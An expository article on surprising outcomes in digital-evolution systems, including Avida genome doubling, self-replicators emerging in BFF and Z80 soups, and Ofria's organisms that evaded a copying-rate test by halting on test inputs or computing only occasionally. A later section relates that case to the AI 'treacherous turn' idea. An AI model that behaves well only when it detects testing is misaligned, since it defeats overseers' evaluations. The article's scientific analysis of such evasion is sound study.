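In 1996 Ray and his colleagues began testing a version of Tierra that ran on several connected computers. Organisms could compare conditions on different machines and send their offspring to the best one. In the first tests, more than 90 per cent of migrants never arrived, even on a local network, and the organisms quickly evolved to reproduce only on their current machine.

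The loss came mainly from the way the software handled messages. Tierra accepted only one incoming message between one organism's turn and the next. The new ancestor was 640 places long, and with five processors its turn could last 3,200 instructions, forty times as long as in the original system. Messages piled up in a small buffer during each turn, and the network software dropped those that did not fit. The organisms had therefore adapted to an overflowing buffer by staying put, although the experiment was designed to encourage migration. Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, changed the system so that each arriving message interrupted Tierra and went into a larger store. He also split genomes into smaller packets, and by October 1996 these changes had largely solved the problem.

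Damaged organisms sent part of the traffic that filled the buffer. The ancestor checked whether its information about another machine was recent by halving the information's age several times. It used the information if the result was zero and otherwise requested an update. A mutation that removed one halving cut the acceptable age by half, so the mutant sent more requests. Each request used only one instruction's worth of the organism's processor time, however much it burdened the network. In early evolution, the volume of requests grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

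The mutants' extra requests probably resulted from damage that selection had not removed, since they brought no obvious benefit. The researchers made each request count as ten instructions and killed any organism that sent one while an earlier reply was still unread. Later they made the virtual machine refresh the information automatically and removed the age check from the ancestor.

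## Avida: a copying loop that doubled the genome

In Avida, as in Tierra, a mutation in an organism's copying routine can change how much it copies. In one experiment, organisms descended from a 50-instruction ancestor began to produce offspring twice as long as themselves. The researchers found the cause only after reviewers questioned the data.

The experiment appears in *Digital Sex* (Misevic, 2006), a Michigan State University doctoral dissertation on how sexual reproduction evolves and affects genomes. Dusan Misevic started 100 sexual and 100 asexual populations from two hand-written ancestors that differed only in their divide instruction. Asexual offspring went straight into the population, while each newly copied genome in the sexual populations waited separately until another arrived, and the two then swapped a stretch of code. Each population held up to 3,600 organisms and evolved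 for more than 10,000 generations.

Misevic, Ofria and the biologist Richard Lenski submitted this work as a paper, and Lehman and colleagues recount that the reviewers pointed out that some of the data unexpectedly had two peaks. There were two types of population, which differed mainly in genome size. One had stayed near 50 instructions, and the other had about twice as many. Thirty-five of the sexual populations ended with an average genome length of at least 100 instructions, compared with 9 of the asexual ones.

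### Why the copying ran past the end

The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, tests whether it was the last one in the genome, and then stops or repeats. According to Lehman and colleagues, the genome doubled when an organism had an odd number of instructions and a mutation put a second copy instruction into this loop. Each pass then copied two instructions but tested only once, after the second.

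An even length causes no trouble. With 50 instructions, the twenty-fifth pass copies numbers 49 and 50, the test finds the end, and the offspring has the normal length. With 51, the twenty-sixth pass copies the last instruction and then, because the genome is circular, the first one again. The test misses the end:

| Pass | Instructions copied so far | Latest instruction copied | Result of the test |
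|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | Number 50 | Continue |
| 26 | 52 | Number 1, for the second time | Continue |
| 50 | 100 | Number 49, for the second time | Continue |
| 51 | 102 | Number 51, for the second time | Stop |

The loop can stop only when the number of instructions copied is a multiple of both 2 and the genome's length. For any odd length, that first happens at twice the length.

The doubled offspring should produce offspring of its own length, because 102 is even and the test detects the end on time. Even if the end of the first half could pass as the end of the genome, the loop would not stop there, because that is instruction 51 and the test checks only even-numbered instructions. If a later insertion made the length 103, the loop could double the genome again.

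Misevic's figures suggest that genomes doubled repeatedly. He gives average lengths for all the populations and for those that stayed below 100 instructions, which lets us estimate the lengths of the rest. The 9 long asexual populations typically had about 130 instructions, which roughly fits a single doubling. The 35 long sexual populations typically had about 330. Growing from 50 to 330 by doubling alone would take between two and three rounds, though smaller insertions and recombination must have contributed too.

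A single mutation can trigger the first doubling, because inserting a copy instruction into the loop of the 50-instruction ancestor also lengthens the genome to 51. In Misevic's runs, an insertion followed about one in 2,000 copied instructions, and the inserted instruction was chosen at random from 26. If the new copy instruction had to land directly before or after the existing one, about one offspring in 26,000 would have the mutation. In a population of 3,600, that is roughly one every seven generations, or more than a thousand over the whole run. Yet 91 of the 100 asexual populations stayed short, so most lineages that doubled must have died out.

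Another, slower route starts with a second copy instruction in a genome of even length. The extra instruction is useful because the organism tests and jumps back only half as often, much as Tierra's 72etq gained from its unrolled loop. Once such organisms are common, any mutation that adds or removes one instruction makes the length odd. At Misevic's rates, this would happen in about one in twenty offspring of a 50-instruction organism.

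### Energy in proportion to length

Avida divides processor time according to a number usually called merit, which Misevic describes as energy. In his experiments, each newborn received a base amount of energy proportional to its genome length. It could multiply this amount by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit numbers, with larger bonuses for harder operations. An organism's expected fitness was its total energy divided by the time it took to produce an offspring.

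Misevic scaled the basal energy by genome length to remove direct selection for small genomes. Without this scaling, an organism of 102 instructions would take nearly twice as long to reproduce as one of 51, and a doubled genome could spread only if it soon brought some large benefit. The scaling also reduces the disadvantage of padding a genome with unused code, and Misevic did not give discouraging padding as the reason for it. Tierra's slicer had the same purpose as Misevic's scaling when Ray set it to a power of one.

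With the scaling, the disadvantage falls mainly on the organism that makes the jump. It has the energy of a 51-instruction organism but must copy 102 instructions, so it reproduces at little more than half the usual rate. Its offspring have twice the basal energy and are no longer at a disadvantage. Doubled reservations in Tierra also brought a benefit only in the next generation.

The offspring may even have a slight advantage over its parent because, as in Tierra, some of an organism's work doesn't grow with its length. Suppose that copying takes two executed instructions for each one copied, and that everything else takes 30. An organism of 51 instructions then executes 132 per offspring, and one of 102 executes 234. The longer organism has twice the energy for 1.77 times the work, an advantage of about 13 per cent. These costs are illustrative, but others would also favour the longer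 organism as long as the second half of its genome adds no work besides copying. Performing the rewarded operations is part of the fixed work, so the gain would be larger for organisms that perform many of them.

Unlike in Tierra, a longer genome also takes up no extra space in the population. Avida keeps its organisms in a grid, one to a cell, and a newborn replaces any organism already in its cell.

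### Limits on division

According to *Divide settings*, a page of Avida's documentation, one of several conditions for an organism to divide is that the offspring's genome must, by default, be between half and twice as long as the parent's. The stated reason is to prevent size changes from getting out of control. An offspring of 102 instructions from a parent of 51 is exactly at the limit. Misevic used default settings except where he says otherwise, so this limit probably applied in his main runs and allowed the doubling. It would have blocked the threefold increase that a loop with three copy instructions would produce in a genome of 50.

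Two other settings specify the minimum share of the offspring's instructions that the parent must have copied and the minimum share of its own instructions that it must have executed. Instructions the parent does not copy are left "as default", so an unfilled place in a newborn Avida organism holds standard content, not leftover code as in Tierra.

The copying minimum, like Tierra's 70 per cent rule, limits how much memory an organism can claim without filling it. The execution minimum limits code that an organism carries but never runs. It is easier to apply in Avida than it would be in Tierra, because an Avida organism runs only its own code.

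The doubled genome meets the copying minimum because the parent copies all 102 instructions. The execution minimum is harder to meet. If the offspring ran only the first half of its genome, it would execute at most 51 of its 102 instructions, so any minimum above one half would make it sterile. At a minimum of exactly one half, it would have to run every instruction in the first half or make up the shortfall by running instructions in the second.

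### What could make a doubled genome spread

The extra code leaves more room for computations to evolve. In an Avida experiment by Lenski and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, different populations evolved the ability to test whether two numbers were equal, using between 17 and 43 instructions. A 50-instruction genome that needed 43 for this operation would have little space for eight others, although one instruction can serve several operations. In a doubled genome, mutations can also alter one copy of a routine while the other keeps working.

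The long-genome populations were much fitter. Misevic's averages imply that the 35 long sexual populations were typically over 400 times as fit as the other 65. For the asexual populations, the difference was about 70-fold. Bonuses multiply, so a few extra operations can produce differences this large. But these numbers alone don't show that length caused the higher fitness, because a population that was already adapting well might have been more likely to keep a doubled genome.

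Misevic obtained better evidence by evolving another 200 populations in which an offspring's length could not differ from its parent's by more than 10 per cent. The typical fitness of the sexual populations was about a twelfth of that in the original runs, and the typical fitness of the asexual populations was a little over half. Because the limit blocked every large change in length, these runs can't isolate the effect of doubling, but they suggest that large changes helped, especially in sexual populations.

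Longer genomes can also spread without being useful at first. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) found that small Avida populations gained longer genomes through slightly harmful insertions, while large populations gained them through rare beneficial ones. A doubling that is almost neutral after its first generation could likewise become common by chance and become useful later.

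Protection from mutation is a less convincing explanation. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved programs in other systems fill with junk, partly because junk makes a random change less likely to hit working code. Junk offers this protection if the number of changes per offspring stays the same as programs grow. In Misevic's runs, every copied instruction carried the same risk, so longer programs had more mutations and their working code was no safer. A typical mutation did do less harm in the long sexual populations, leaving about 60 per cent of an organism's fitness compared with 19 per cent in the short ones. But offspring received about one mutation on average at a length of 330 instructions, while only about one in six received any at a length of 57.

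Misevic suggests that sex made doublings more frequent, made the larger genomes more valuable by producing better combinations of code, or both. His method of recombination could produce odd lengths quickly. It sets the ends of the exchanged stretch as fractions of each genome, so organisms of 50 and 60 instructions that exchange half their code have two offspring of 55. But this method also breaks up doubled genomes while they are rare. If an organism of 102 instructions exchanges a third of its code with one of 51, their offspring have 85 and 68, and neither has two complete copies. Because sex works against new doublings, more sexual populations probably had long genomes partly because those genomes were more valuable, though Misevic did not test the two explanations separately.

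### Checking the original result

The doubling mattered for the paper because it was much more common in the sexual populations, and some measurements depended on genome length. One of them, physical modularity, describes how close together the instructions for each operation are. To calculate it, Misevic replaced each instruction in turn with an inert placeholder and recorded which operations stopped working. He then took the average distance between the instructions an operation needed, doubled it, divided by the genome's length, and subtracted the result from 1.

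A longer genome can therefore score higher without any change in the working code. If the instructions for an operation are on average 8 places apart, the score is 0.68 in a genome of 50 and 0.84 in a genome of 100. The sexual populations might have appeared more modular just because the genome had doubled in more of them.

To deal with this, Misevic repeated the analysis without the populations that averaged 100 instructions or more, and ran the 200 new populations with the 10 per cent limit. In those runs, the virtual machine checked the offspring's length before each division and skipped the divide instruction if the length differed too much from the parent's.

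| Populations | Typical length, sexual and asexual | Physical modularity, sexual and asexual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original populations | 105 and 71 | 0.824 and 0.699 | 0.125 |
| Only those shorter than 100 | 57 and 67 | 0.775 and 0.689 | 0.086 |
| New runs with the 10 per cent limit | 50 and 70 | 0.717 and 0.694 | 0.023 |

The sexual populations remained significantly more modular in both checks, but with the limit in place the difference was less than a fifth of its original size. Part of this decline arose because the asexual genomes were now longer, which raised their modularity scores. A related measure, which describes how little the code for different operations overlaps, no longer differed significantly in the new runs. Misevic's conclusion about the direction of the effect still holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whether genomes can double.

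The 10 per cent limit left the flaw in the copying loop. An organism with an odd length and two copy instructions would still copy its genome twice but would then fail to divide, so a mutation that would otherwise have doubled the genome made the organism sterile. Genomes could still grow gradually, and those in the asexual populations still reached about 70 instructions.

### A parallel with biology

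In his dissertation, Misevic treats the doubling as a complication. He writes that the organism's program "failed to detect that the genome had already been copied", and discusses the remedies in an appendix on resolving genome-length issues. Twelve years later, he was one of the three lead organisers of the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which presents the same event as an example of digital evolution producing something also found in nature. The collection does not list the doubling in its separate category for bugs that evolution reveals and exploits.

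That choice is reasonable because the virtual machine executed every instruction correctly. The failure came from a mutation in the organism's own copying routine, which mutations are supposed to be able to alter. Lehman and colleagues add that duplication was already known to be theoretically possible in Avida. The researchers had not foreseen how it would happen or why the change in length would be so sharp. Some living things have also duplicated their whole genomes, so a biologist could see the result as evidence that the system behaves like life.

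One of the collection's purposes was to persuade biologists of this. Lehman and colleagues complain that people dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation", and a resemblance to nature answers that charge better if no programmer planned it. They therefore had a reason to emphasise the resemblance, though that doesn't make it false.

However, the Avida case resembles genome doubling in living cells more in its outcome than in its cause. Living cells usually double their genomes when copied chromosomes fail to separate, whereas the Avida organism kept copying because its loop checked for the end only every second instruction. This depended on how the ancestor and its end test were written. If the test had checked whether the loop had reached or passed the end, an organism of 51 instructions with two copy instructions would have stopped at 52. Lehman and colleagues call the mechanism "unintended"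 and attribute it to a detail of how Avida organisms reproduce. The doubling therefore came from an implementation quirk, although the virtual machine's code had no errors, and it probably helped many of the populations in which it spread.

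## Avida: organisms that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop a population of organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant on its own and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because some organisms had evolved to copy slowly only during the test.

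### Why Ofria wanted copying rates to stay level

According to Lehman and colleagues, the experiment was part of research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Under those conditions, the fastest copier does not always win. Caltech describes a study in which researchers made 12 pairs of digital genotypes compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower genotype began to outcompete the faster one as the mutation rate rose.

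The slower genotypes won because mutations harmed them less. Suppose one genotype makes ten offspring in the time another makes six. If 90 per cent of the faster genotype's offspring and 98 per cent of the slower one's stay healthy despite mutations, the faster genotype leads by 9 healthy offspring to 5.9. If a higher mutation rate lowers those shares to 40 and 85 per cent, the slower genotype leads by 5.1 to 4. Researchers call this effect "survival of the flattest" and later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

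Ofria wanted to separate this robustness from the extra speed that Avida's organisms gain by performing computations. According to the *Tasks* entry in the glossary of Avida's documentation, the virtual machine checks every number an organism outputs against its inputs to see whether the organism has completed a rewarded operation. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) lists the standard rewards, which range from doubling an organism's speed for the simplest operations to multiplying it by 32 for comparing two binary numbers digit by digit and recording whether each pair of digits matches. A population that kept gaining such rewards could become more successful without becoming more robust.

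### Organisms that halted on the test's inputs

Ofria therefore configured Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. Avida removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent and otherwise let it join the population. The test environment was probably Avida's Test CPU, which researchers use to predict how many offspring an organism will produce. Covert describes it as separate virtual hardware identical to the population's.

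Ofria was at first confused when copying rates began to rise. He discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs, whereas inputs in the population varied. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator.

The organisms could stop copying during tests without having any concept of a test. They already read inputs and computed with them, so a mutation could make copying depend on a number that these computations left in a register. Each register holds 32 binary digits, according to TeachEngineering's *Introduction to the Avida Digital Life Platform*, but an organism would not have to check them all. If it stopped copying whenever five particular digits matched those of the test input, it would stop in every test but only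 about once in 32 times in the population, where the digits were random.

Once halting had evolved, the screening may have helped to preserve it. If the system used test results for parents as well as for mutants, a parent that halted would have a recorded copying rate of zero. Even ordinary copying by its mutant offspring would then count as an improvement, so the system would remove any that no longer halted in the test. Offspring that still halted would pass, however fast they copied in the population.

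This would also explain why rates stayed level at first. Halting brings no benefit by itself, so it had to arise by chance, either before or together with a mutation that increased speed.

Ofria had no obvious reason to remove mutants that seemed sterile, since a truly sterile organism leaves no descendants. But organisms that tested as sterile were reproducing in the population, and comparing the test results with the population records would have revealed this.

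### Random inputs and occasional computation

Ofria's first fix was to draw the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population. An organism that stopped copying only when it received the old test numbers would then rarely stop during a test, so the test would measure its real copying speed. The fix helped, but copying rates continued to rise.

The organisms now performed the rewarded computations only some of the time. If a mutant happened not to perform them during its test, it passed and could perform them later in the population. The test conditions now matched those in the population, but a single test could not show how an organism would behave on other occasions.

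Lehman and colleagues do not say where the organisms got their randomness. Covert notes that the number of instructions an organism executes to make an offspring is almost always deterministic, so the most likely source is the inputs. An organism that performed an operation only when a certain digit of its input was 1 would do so about half the time. If the organisms worked this way, their behaviour depended on the inputs both before and after the repair.

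A simple model illustrates the advantage, though it does not come from Ofria's account. Suppose that an organism performs a speed-giving operation with probability p each time it runs, and that it fails the test if it performs the operation there. Its chance of passing is 1 − p. Its chance of passing and then performing the operation in its first run in the population is p(1 − p):

| Chance of performing the operation (p) | Chance of passing the test (1 − p) | Chance of passing and then performing it |
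|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest at one half. An organism that always performs the operation never passes, and one that never performs it gains nothing from passing.

The best value of p also depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the system tests every offspring once, and performing the operation multiplies an organism's number of offspring by b. On average, the organism then does (1 − p)(1 + p(b − 1)) times as well as one that never performs the operation. If b is 2, this factor is less than 1 for any p above zero, so the losses in the test outweigh the gain. If b is 4, the best p is one third, which gives a factor of 1.33. If b is 32, the best p is just under one half, which gives a factor of about 8.3.

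Testing each mutant several times would have reduced the advantage but might not have removed it. In this model, with n tests per offspring, performing the operation occasionally is advantageous whenever b is greater than n + 1. Ten tests would therefore remove the advantage for rewards of 2, 4 and 8, but not for 16 and 32. Removing it for a reward of 32 would take 31 tests, and Covert reports that even ordinary use of the Test CPU during a run slows Avida considerably. The real advantage was probably larger than in the model, because Ofria's system tested only mutants, not exact copies of organisms that had already passed.

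### The repair that worked

Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the population itself. During the run, the system removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

Under this approach, organisms had no separate test environment in which to behave differently. It also removed the advantage of performing a computation only occasionally, because an organism could benefit from doing so only by copying faster in the population, where the system was now measuring the organism.

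Lehman and colleagues do not explain how the system estimated these rates, or whether it compared an organism with its fastest ancestor or with some average. The choice would matter in a study of high mutation rates. If the system compared each organism only with its parent, a lineage that lost speed through a harmful mutation could never regain it, because any recovery would count as an improvement. If it compared each organism with its fastest ancestor, the lineage could recover its old rate but not exceed it.

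### Where the fault lay

The virtual machine seems to have executed the organisms' instructions correctly, and organisms in Avida normally use inputs to decide what to do. In other experiments, organisms evolved to sense which environment they were in and run different code in each. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity and regard it as an ordinary adaptation.

Ofria meant the two environments to be equivalent, but an organism's code could use their inputs, which were incidental to his purpose, to detect which one it was running in. This flaw was in the implementation of the experiment, not in the virtual machine. After he removed the difference, the remaining problem was that he treated one run as a reliable measure of behaviour that varied from run to run.

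Researchers commonly randomise incidental details to prevent such exploits, and sometimes that is enough. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem because those networks relied only on the alternation. In Ofria's experiment, however, an organism that could not distinguish the test from the population could still gain by varying its behaviour.

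Ofria's screening was particularly vulnerable because it removed the organisms that would otherwise have left the most offspring. Any mutation that lowered an organism's test result without slowing its replication in the population could therefore bring a large advantage. Covert later used the Test CPU instead to remove mutants that did worse than their parents. An organism that did well in his test but badly in the population would pass but leave few descendants, so selection would not favour the mismatch.

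Some mutations could also get past the screening by damaging an organism's copying loop, so that its offspring contained further insertions or deletions. A similar loop doubled genomes in Misevic's experiment. These later changes made it difficult to exclude a whole class of mutations, so Covert sterilised every organism whose copying was unstable. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Ofria took a similar precaution.

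*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents the Avida case as a real example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well under observation and differently once it is free. Under Muehlhauser's definition, the system must detect that someone is testing it and hide undesired properties during the test. The halting organisms fit this definition if "detect" means only that their behaviour depended on the test's inputs. The organisms that occasionally performed computations do not fit it, because they followed the same rule in both environments and some of them passed by luck. Bostrom's argument also concerns a system intelligent enough to realise that good behaviour will get it released, and Avida's organisms had no such understanding.

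### Differences between the accounts

The science writer Carl Zimmer (2005) interviewed Ofria and told the story in *Discover* thirteen years before Lehman and colleagues did. Zimmer wrote that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped organisms from adapting. Lehman and colleagues give the more specific aim of studying robustness. The two accounts are compatible, since Ofria prevented adaptation in order to isolate robustness.

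The accounts differ more over what the organisms did. Zimmer writes that they "stopped processing numbers" during the test, which would have hidden the extra speed but left ordinary copying intact. Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms stopped copying. Either behaviour would pass the test, and an organism whose whole program halted would do both. Their later account is probably more reliable, because Ofria was a co-author and it gives more detail about the experiment, but he was recalling events from many years earlier.

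Zimmer mentions none of the repairs and quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting", but Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria eventually succeeded. Either Ofria found the successful repair after the interview, or Zimmer left it out of the article.

The date of the experiment could help to decide between these possibilities, but it is uncertain. Zimmer (2005) says in *Aliens Invade East Lansing*, a note published on 8 January, that his article is in the magazine's February issue, so the interview took place by early January at the latest. The article places the experiment "not long ago". Muehlhauser links it to research published in 2001, because Lehman and colleagues cite that research when they introduce the experiment, though they don't say when Ofria carried it out. If Muehlhauser is right, Ofria had probably found the repair years before he spoke to Zimmer.

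Neither Zimmer nor Lehman and colleagues say how many populations evolved the behaviour. They also don't print the code of an organism that halted, so readers can't check the mechanism instruction by instruction, as they can with Ray's listings from Tierra. The broad outline is still credible, because both accounts come from the person who ran the experiment, and in both the organisms escaped removal because of how they responded to the test inputs.

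## Replicators that arose from random code

Runs of Tierra and Avida begin with a hand-written ancestor, so the organisms inherit a working copying routine. Other researchers have filled a virtual machine with random instructions to see whether self-copying programs would appear. Such programs have to copy themselves with whatever instructions the machine offers, including some that programmers normally use for other things. They also depend on details that few programmers think about, such as where a pointer starts or what an instruction does when the stack is empty.

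### Coreworld and Amoeba

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which players write short programs that try to crash each other in a shared memory. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) used its instructions in a simulator without players, an early version of the system known as Coreworld. Its memory is a ring of 3,584 locations, each holding one of ten instructions. Up to 220 instruction pointers move round the ring and execute the instructions they reach. A move instruction copies the content of one location to another, sometimes with a mutation. A split instruction creates a second pointer, and a data instruction kills any pointer that reaches it.

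In this world, a single move instruction can replicate by copying itself into the next position. It needs no loop, because the virtual machine automatically advances the pointer to the copy and executes it, and this repeats around the ring.

Memories that began with random instructions mostly ended up full of traps. In one run, 212 of the 220 pointers were stuck after 435,000 updates, each at a jump that led back to itself. The jumps did this because their targets were plain numbers instead of addresses, and the simulator treated such a jump as pointing to its own location.

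More happened when Rasmussen and his colleagues added MICE, an eight-instruction replicator that had won a Core War tournament. Their best-known results are therefore a mixed case, since a human programmer had written the copying loop. Mutations soon broke the copies of MICE but left behind loops that kept copying a single instruction, and the outcome depended on which instruction they copied. One memory ended with 2,859 compare instructions, while another had 1,323 add instructions and only 78 active pointers. Activity usually collapsed when the move instructions had almost disappeared, because they did the copying and caused most of the mutations.

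In other runs, a mixture of move and split instructions took over and withstood mutation. The moves copied more moves and splits, and the splits supplied pointers to execute them. This worked with the instructions in almost any order, so the mixture could persist without a fixed sequence. Rasmussen and colleagues note that it never made a true copy of itself.

Amoeba, a later system modelled on Tierra, did produce replicators from random instructions. Its designers chose 32 instructions so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven, because neighbours shared their instruction pointers. Tierra's cooperating organisms saved code in a similar way. In a later version of Amoeba, described in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer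 World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017), some instructions first became more common than others, then short blocks of code spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combined into replicators.

### A soup of 64-byte programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller language called BFF, which extends the eight-command language Brainfuck. A BFF program has a read head and a write head, which both point to places in the same memory as the program itself. Four instructions move the heads left or right, two add or subtract one at the read head, and two copy a byte from one head to the other. The last two are brackets that enclose a loop, which repeats until the read head is on a zero. BFF has only these ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing when executed.

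The soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the software pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one memory of 128 bytes, and runs it from the first byte for at most 8,192 steps. It then cuts the memory in half and returns both halves to the soup. The software never adds, removes or copies programs, so a program can spread only by overwriting its partners.

To detect replicators, Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues measured what they call high-order entropy:

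high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the soup's bytes, which is high when many byte values are about equally common. K is the length of the shortest description of the soup, and n is its number of bytes. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers used the soup's compressed size instead. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and can't be compressed, so the measure is about zero. If every program were a copy of one program whose 64 bytes were all different, H would be 6 bits, but the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the measure would be close to 6.

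The measure rose sharply in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. Only 3 in 1,000 soups showed this rise within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers placed one hand-written replicator in each soup. Random initialisation alone therefore explains few of the takeovers. Switching off background mutation made little difference, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

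### How one replicator worked

One of the evolved replicators begins with these eight symbols:

| Symbols | Effect |
|---|---|
| `[[` | Begin two loops, one inside the other |
| `{` | Move the write head one place left |
| `.` | Copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
| `>` | Move the read head one place right |
| `]` | Repeat the inner loop unless the read head is on a zero |
| `-` | Subtract one from the byte at the read head |
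| `]` | Repeat the outer loop unless that byte is now zero |

Both heads start at position 0. The write head's first step left takes it off the front of the memory, and it reaches the partner only because positions wrap around to the far end. The first byte goes to position 127, the second to position 126, and so on, so the copy is backward. A backward copy would normally be useless, but this program is a palindrome. The same eight symbols appear in reverse order at its other end, with inactive bytes between them, so the copy is identical to the original.

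Copying each byte takes four steps, and the copy is complete after 256 steps. The loop then continues and copies the partner's half back over the original, which does no harm because reversing a palindrome leaves it unchanged.

The outer loop appears to protect the program against zeros. If the read head lands on a zero, the inner loop ends too early. Subtracting 1 then turns the zero into 255, since a byte can't hold a negative number, and the outer loop restarts the copying. In a run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 and could not handle zeros. After a period of what they call "zero-poisoning", a different family of replicators took over.

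This replicator would fail at its first move if the memory had hard edges. In a version of BFF with one long memory instead of separate programs, the starting positions of the heads also determined what kind of replicator evolved. When both heads started at the instruction pointer, simple replicators without loops quickly took over. Replicators with loops arose only after the researchers moved one head's starting position ahead, for example by 12 or 16 places.

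### How far the language decides the odds

Two years later, an overlapping team at Google revised the conclusion about self-modification. Because high-order entropy rises only after replicators have taken over, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs instead. Their detector runs a program next to random bytes, takes what the run leaves in the half that held those bytes, runs that next to new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. It does this along several parallel lines and counts how many of the 64 bytes survive consistently. A program that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator.

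They then compared a BFF soup with programs that a random number generator had written from scratch:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
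| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Raising the share of instructions from about 4 per cent to 50 per cent made replicators more than 60 times as common. A designer who assigned more byte values to instructions might therefore see replicators much sooner without changing what any instruction does.

The last row shows an even smaller change. Making the inactive value 64 more common increased the number of replicators almost fivefold. In this version of BFF, a value of 64 can make the heads start 64 places apart, which puts them at the same point in the two programs. A program can then copy itself without first aligning the heads.

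Knierim and colleagues conclude that suitably tuned random mutation is at least as good as interaction at finding replicators. But when they changed only 1 to 2 per cent of the bytes at a time, as the soup does, and drew new bytes in the soup's own proportions, they had to test 10 to 19 million programs per replicator, which is slower than the soup. At this mutation rate, random mutation was faster than the soup only when they chose better byte proportions by hand. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, because programs that mutate separately can't overwrite each other.

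### Replicators of one and two bytes

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also tried a variant of Forth, a language whose instructions take their inputs from a stack. One instruction takes an address from the stack and copies the byte there to the address 64 bytes later. If the stack is empty, the interpreter evidently uses address zero. A program that begins with this instruction therefore copies its first byte, the instruction itself, to the start of its partner, which makes this one byte a complete replicator.

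Almost all the Forth soups changed within 1,000 epochs, and replicators that copied whole programs soon evolved from the one-byte version. The one-byte version depends on the interpreter continuing to run when a program takes a value from an empty stack. Another Forth variant, which used one long memory, treated this as an error and ended execution.

Replicators on an emulated Intel 8080, a real processor, were nearly as short. They consisted of two bytes repeated, such as 01 and c5 (in hexadecimal notation, which writes each byte as two characters). If execution begins at 01, this happens:

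1. The processor reads 01 as an instruction to load the next two bytes, c5 and 01, into a pair of registers.
2. It reads the following byte, c5, as an instruction to push that pair onto the stack.
3. The push writes the two values into memory, and the next byte is 01 again, so the process repeats.

The processor reads the byte c5 first as data and then as an instruction. Successive pushes write the same alternating pattern elsewhere in memory. If execution begins at c5 instead, the first push writes two zeros because the registers are still empty. This error is harmless because a zero does nothing when executed on the 8080. These replicators have no loop, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one with a loop evolve on this processor.

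### Stack pushes and block copies on the Z80

The experiments on an emulated Zilog Z80, another real processor, used 16-byte programs on a grid. The software joined neighbouring programs in pairs and ran each pair for 256 instructions. Random programs often refer to addresses outside the pair's 32 bytes of memory, so the software wrapped every address to stay within that range.

The early replicators copied themselves with push instructions, which programmers normally use to save a register's contents. The Z80's stack pointer starts at the end of the address space, and pushes fill memory from there towards the front. With addresses wrapped, the end of the address space falls at the end of the second program. Each push by the first program therefore wrote two bytes into the second. The researchers had added the wrapping to keep random programs inside their memory, and the starting position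 was the processor's default.

Several such replicators often coexisted until replicators that used LDIR or LDDR displaced them. Each of these instructions copies a whole block of memory. Programmers already use them for copying, so only the early replicators gave an instruction a new purpose.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, examined this change more closely. They gave 32-byte Z80 programs a mathematical task each. A program that computed the right answers became more likely to meet a partner, but it still had to copy itself. The push replicators again came first. They alternated instructions that load two bytes with instructions that push them, and needed all 32 bytes to make a full copy. LDIR needed only a few bytes once the registers held the right addresses, which left room for code to solve the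 task.

The tasks sped up the switch to LDIR, but it also happened without them. Cicala and his colleagues tested both kinds of replicator after one, four and eight random mutations, and those with LDIR kept working more often. This would favour them even in a soup where nothing rewarded spare room.

The researchers then removed LDIR and its close relatives LDI and LDDR from the language. Replicators emerged that used LDD instead. Because LDD copies only one byte at a time, these replicators needed their own loop. They displaced the push replicators much more slowly, and without tasks the displacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

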